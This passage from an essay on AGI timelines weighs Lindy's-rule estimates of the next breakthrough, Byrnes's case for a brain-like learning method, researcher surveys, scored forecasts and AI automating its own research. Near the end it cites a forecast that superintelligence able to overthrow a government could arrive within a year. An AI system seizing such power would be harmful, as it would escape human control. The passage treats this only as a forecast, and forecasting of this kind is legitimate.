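| The first trainable networks (about 1958) | 68 | 23 | 68 | 13% |

Alexander's choices suit the critics he has in mind, since LeCun accepts deep learning but not LLMs, and Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. But AlexNet's basic design existed by 1998 and its training method by 1986. If the missing idea is as fundamental as backpropagation, the rule gives only a one-in-five chance of finding it in the next ten years. Someone who rejects neural networks would expect an even longer wait, though Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use them, because the brain is a neural network.

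### Does the rule suit scientific discovery?

One can test the rule on the past using Alexander's own list, which has no landmark between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. In 1976 the rule would have predicted a median wait of nine years, and the actual wait was 34. In 2016 it would have predicted a median of six years, and the transformer appeared in one. Neither case refutes the rule, which gave a 21% chance of waiting at least 34 years in the first case and a 14% chance of waiting a year or less in the second. But the rule is hard to refute with any result, because it spreads probability over such a wide range of waits.

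The rule also fails for anything new. In 2018, when the transformer was a year old, it gave an even chance of an equally important advance by 2019. The rule assumes we know nothing about where we are in an approach's life, but someone who has just watched a breakthrough knows that the approach is at its beginning.

AI also has far more researchers and computers than it did in 2017. Alexander argues that growing fields usually add researchers about as fast as discoveries get harder, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. Because AI research has grown unusually fast, he treats Lindy's estimate as an upper bound. That is too confident, because the rule estimates when the next advance of a given size will come, and that advance may not be the one AGI needs. The next transformer-sized advance might make video generation much better without improving continual learning.

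The estimate of a 25% chance within three years doesn't depend much on the rule used to reach it. If breakthroughs came at random at a steady rate, with the same median wait of nine years, the chance would reach 25% after 3.7 years instead of three. So with a nine-year median, an early breakthrough is a serious possibility under either formula.

A new method would also need time to develop. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. If LLMs stopped improving, he expects companies would spend a few months trying existing proposals, then resume scaling. This may be right if the next method runs well on existing chips and data. But researchers already had convolutional networks in 1998, and they had to wait 14 years for ImageNet and fast enough GPUs. If the next method learns from physical experience,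 they might also have to wait for a suitable dataset.

The next breakthrough may also be too gradual for anyone to identify. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes, not to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Even at threefold a year, the lowest rate they cite for training, such changes would cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of almost 20,000 in nine years. However, reducing the compute needed for existing abilities would not necessarily give AI the ones it lacks.

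### Byrnes and the brain-like method

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, agrees with the critics that LLMs will never become AGI, and finds this alarming. In a 2025 essay he argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple, general-purpose learning method that nobody has discovered yet. His reasons are that the genome is too small to specify a complicated method, and that people went from living on the savannah to farming, doing science and building rockets with the same brain design and almost no further evolution.

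Byrnes guessed that researchers would find this method, or something like it, in 5 to 25 years. He expects the transition after that to be very fast, with at most two years between the first impressive results and superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better than people in almost every field. He argues that an LLM gets much of its ability easily, by imitating human text, while a brain-like system would have to learn from its own experience, as AlphaZero did. Its developers would therefore have to do most of the difficult work before anyone else noticed, and once it matched people, a little more work would take it past them. He thinks it could train on something like one gaming graphics card, whereas AlexNet needed two much slower ones.

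The hardware claim is the easiest to question. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. If each corresponds to a one-byte parameter, the network needs 100 terabytes of memory, about 3,000 times the capacity of a 32-gigabyte card. Many connections may be redundant, but the network would fit on the card only if removing them cut the memory needed by that factor.

Another reply is that LLMs do lack something, perhaps an equivalent of the older brain regions that supply motivation. The cortex may do roughly what a transformer does, which is to build a model that predicts what comes next. If so, AGI might be an LLM with additions, and the transition could be gradual.

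Sceptics also ask why nobody has found so valuable a method already. Byrnes answered that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick discovery, since the Riemann hypothesis was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. That was a fair point in 2025, but he had also written that LLMs have a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, and that they would help to find the next method only as a search engine does. Levent Alpöge has since proved the hypothesis with an LLM, Claude, that did much of the work. The ceiling is therefore not a general one, though it may still exist in fields where nobody can check the answers.

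His strongest evidence is the brain, which shows that a learning method can need far less data than an LLM does. It doesn't show that the method is simple enough to find soon. One reason to think the search has become easier is that experiments on the scale of a brain are now affordable. By one rough estimate, a human brain performs 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a lifetime, and in 2025 that much computing cost about $200,000.

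### What researchers expected

The best-known survey on whether AI needs a new approach comes from a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The panel reported that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. A researcher could give that answer and still expect AGI to come from deep learning with better training methods, so the result is evidence of doubt about scaling alone, not about neural networks.

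Ilya Sutskever, once among the strongest believers in scale, said something similar in November 2025. He thought the age of scaling had run from about 2020 to 2025 and AI was returning to an age of research, this time with much bigger computers. He also thought that models generalised far worse than people do, and that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away. A few months later, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster. New research may have caused this, so it doesn't contradict him, but it suggests that a return to research need not mean a pause in progress.

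Researchers' opinions about dates deserve less weight than their opinions about methods. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium problems, seven famous questions with million-dollar prizes, was about 2054. AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about the prospects for AGI, had given only a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

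### How recent forecasts fared

Todd also checked other forecasts from the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
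| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress: annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

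Some predictions were more accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and by Todd's account events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a more favorable assessment of forecasters overall. The median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same group was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but fairly close on the rest. Those forecasts looked only about a year ahead, which may be why they were much more accurate than the ones in the table.

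Todd explains his errors by saying that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Reasoning models were a much smaller change than AlexNet, and everyone making these forecasts knew about them, yet they still made the forecasts less accurate. Forecasters would find it even harder to account for a method that nobody has invented yet.

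### Could AI find the next method itself?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, would have said earlier this year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel recalls arguing for the past year and a half that LLMs' poor ability to learn limits how useful they are at work. He shortened his forecast because of the prospect that AI will do the research that fixes this weakness.

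Patel thinks AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, which it can test by experiment. He reports that METR concluded Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks is twice as fast as a year ago, mostly because the company uses AI so heavily. Anthropic says Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February. If research everywhere doubled in speed and breakthroughs came twice as often, Lindy's median for a transformer-sized advance would fall from nine years to four and a half.

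One of Patel's examples is the transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes someone could have invented it two years earlier, because other researchers had already identified attention as a way to carry information across long sequences. Thousands of tireless AI agents might do well at trying many combinations of known ideas. AlexNet is a less encouraging precedent, because a lack of data and hardware held it back, not a lack of ideas. Toby Ord adds that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields, which a deeper breakthrough may require.

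Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the study of algorithmic progress in image recognition, is more doubtful for a related reason. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel interviews him and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on *AI 2027*. They disagree about whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Erdil puts the chance of such a runaway process in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does the research.

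Christiano's forecast is now closer to Kokotajlo's. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year. These forecasts concern different events, so the dates aren't strictly comparable, but some of the disagreement will be resolved soon. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online shop Steam and robots that fold laundry about as fast as people do.
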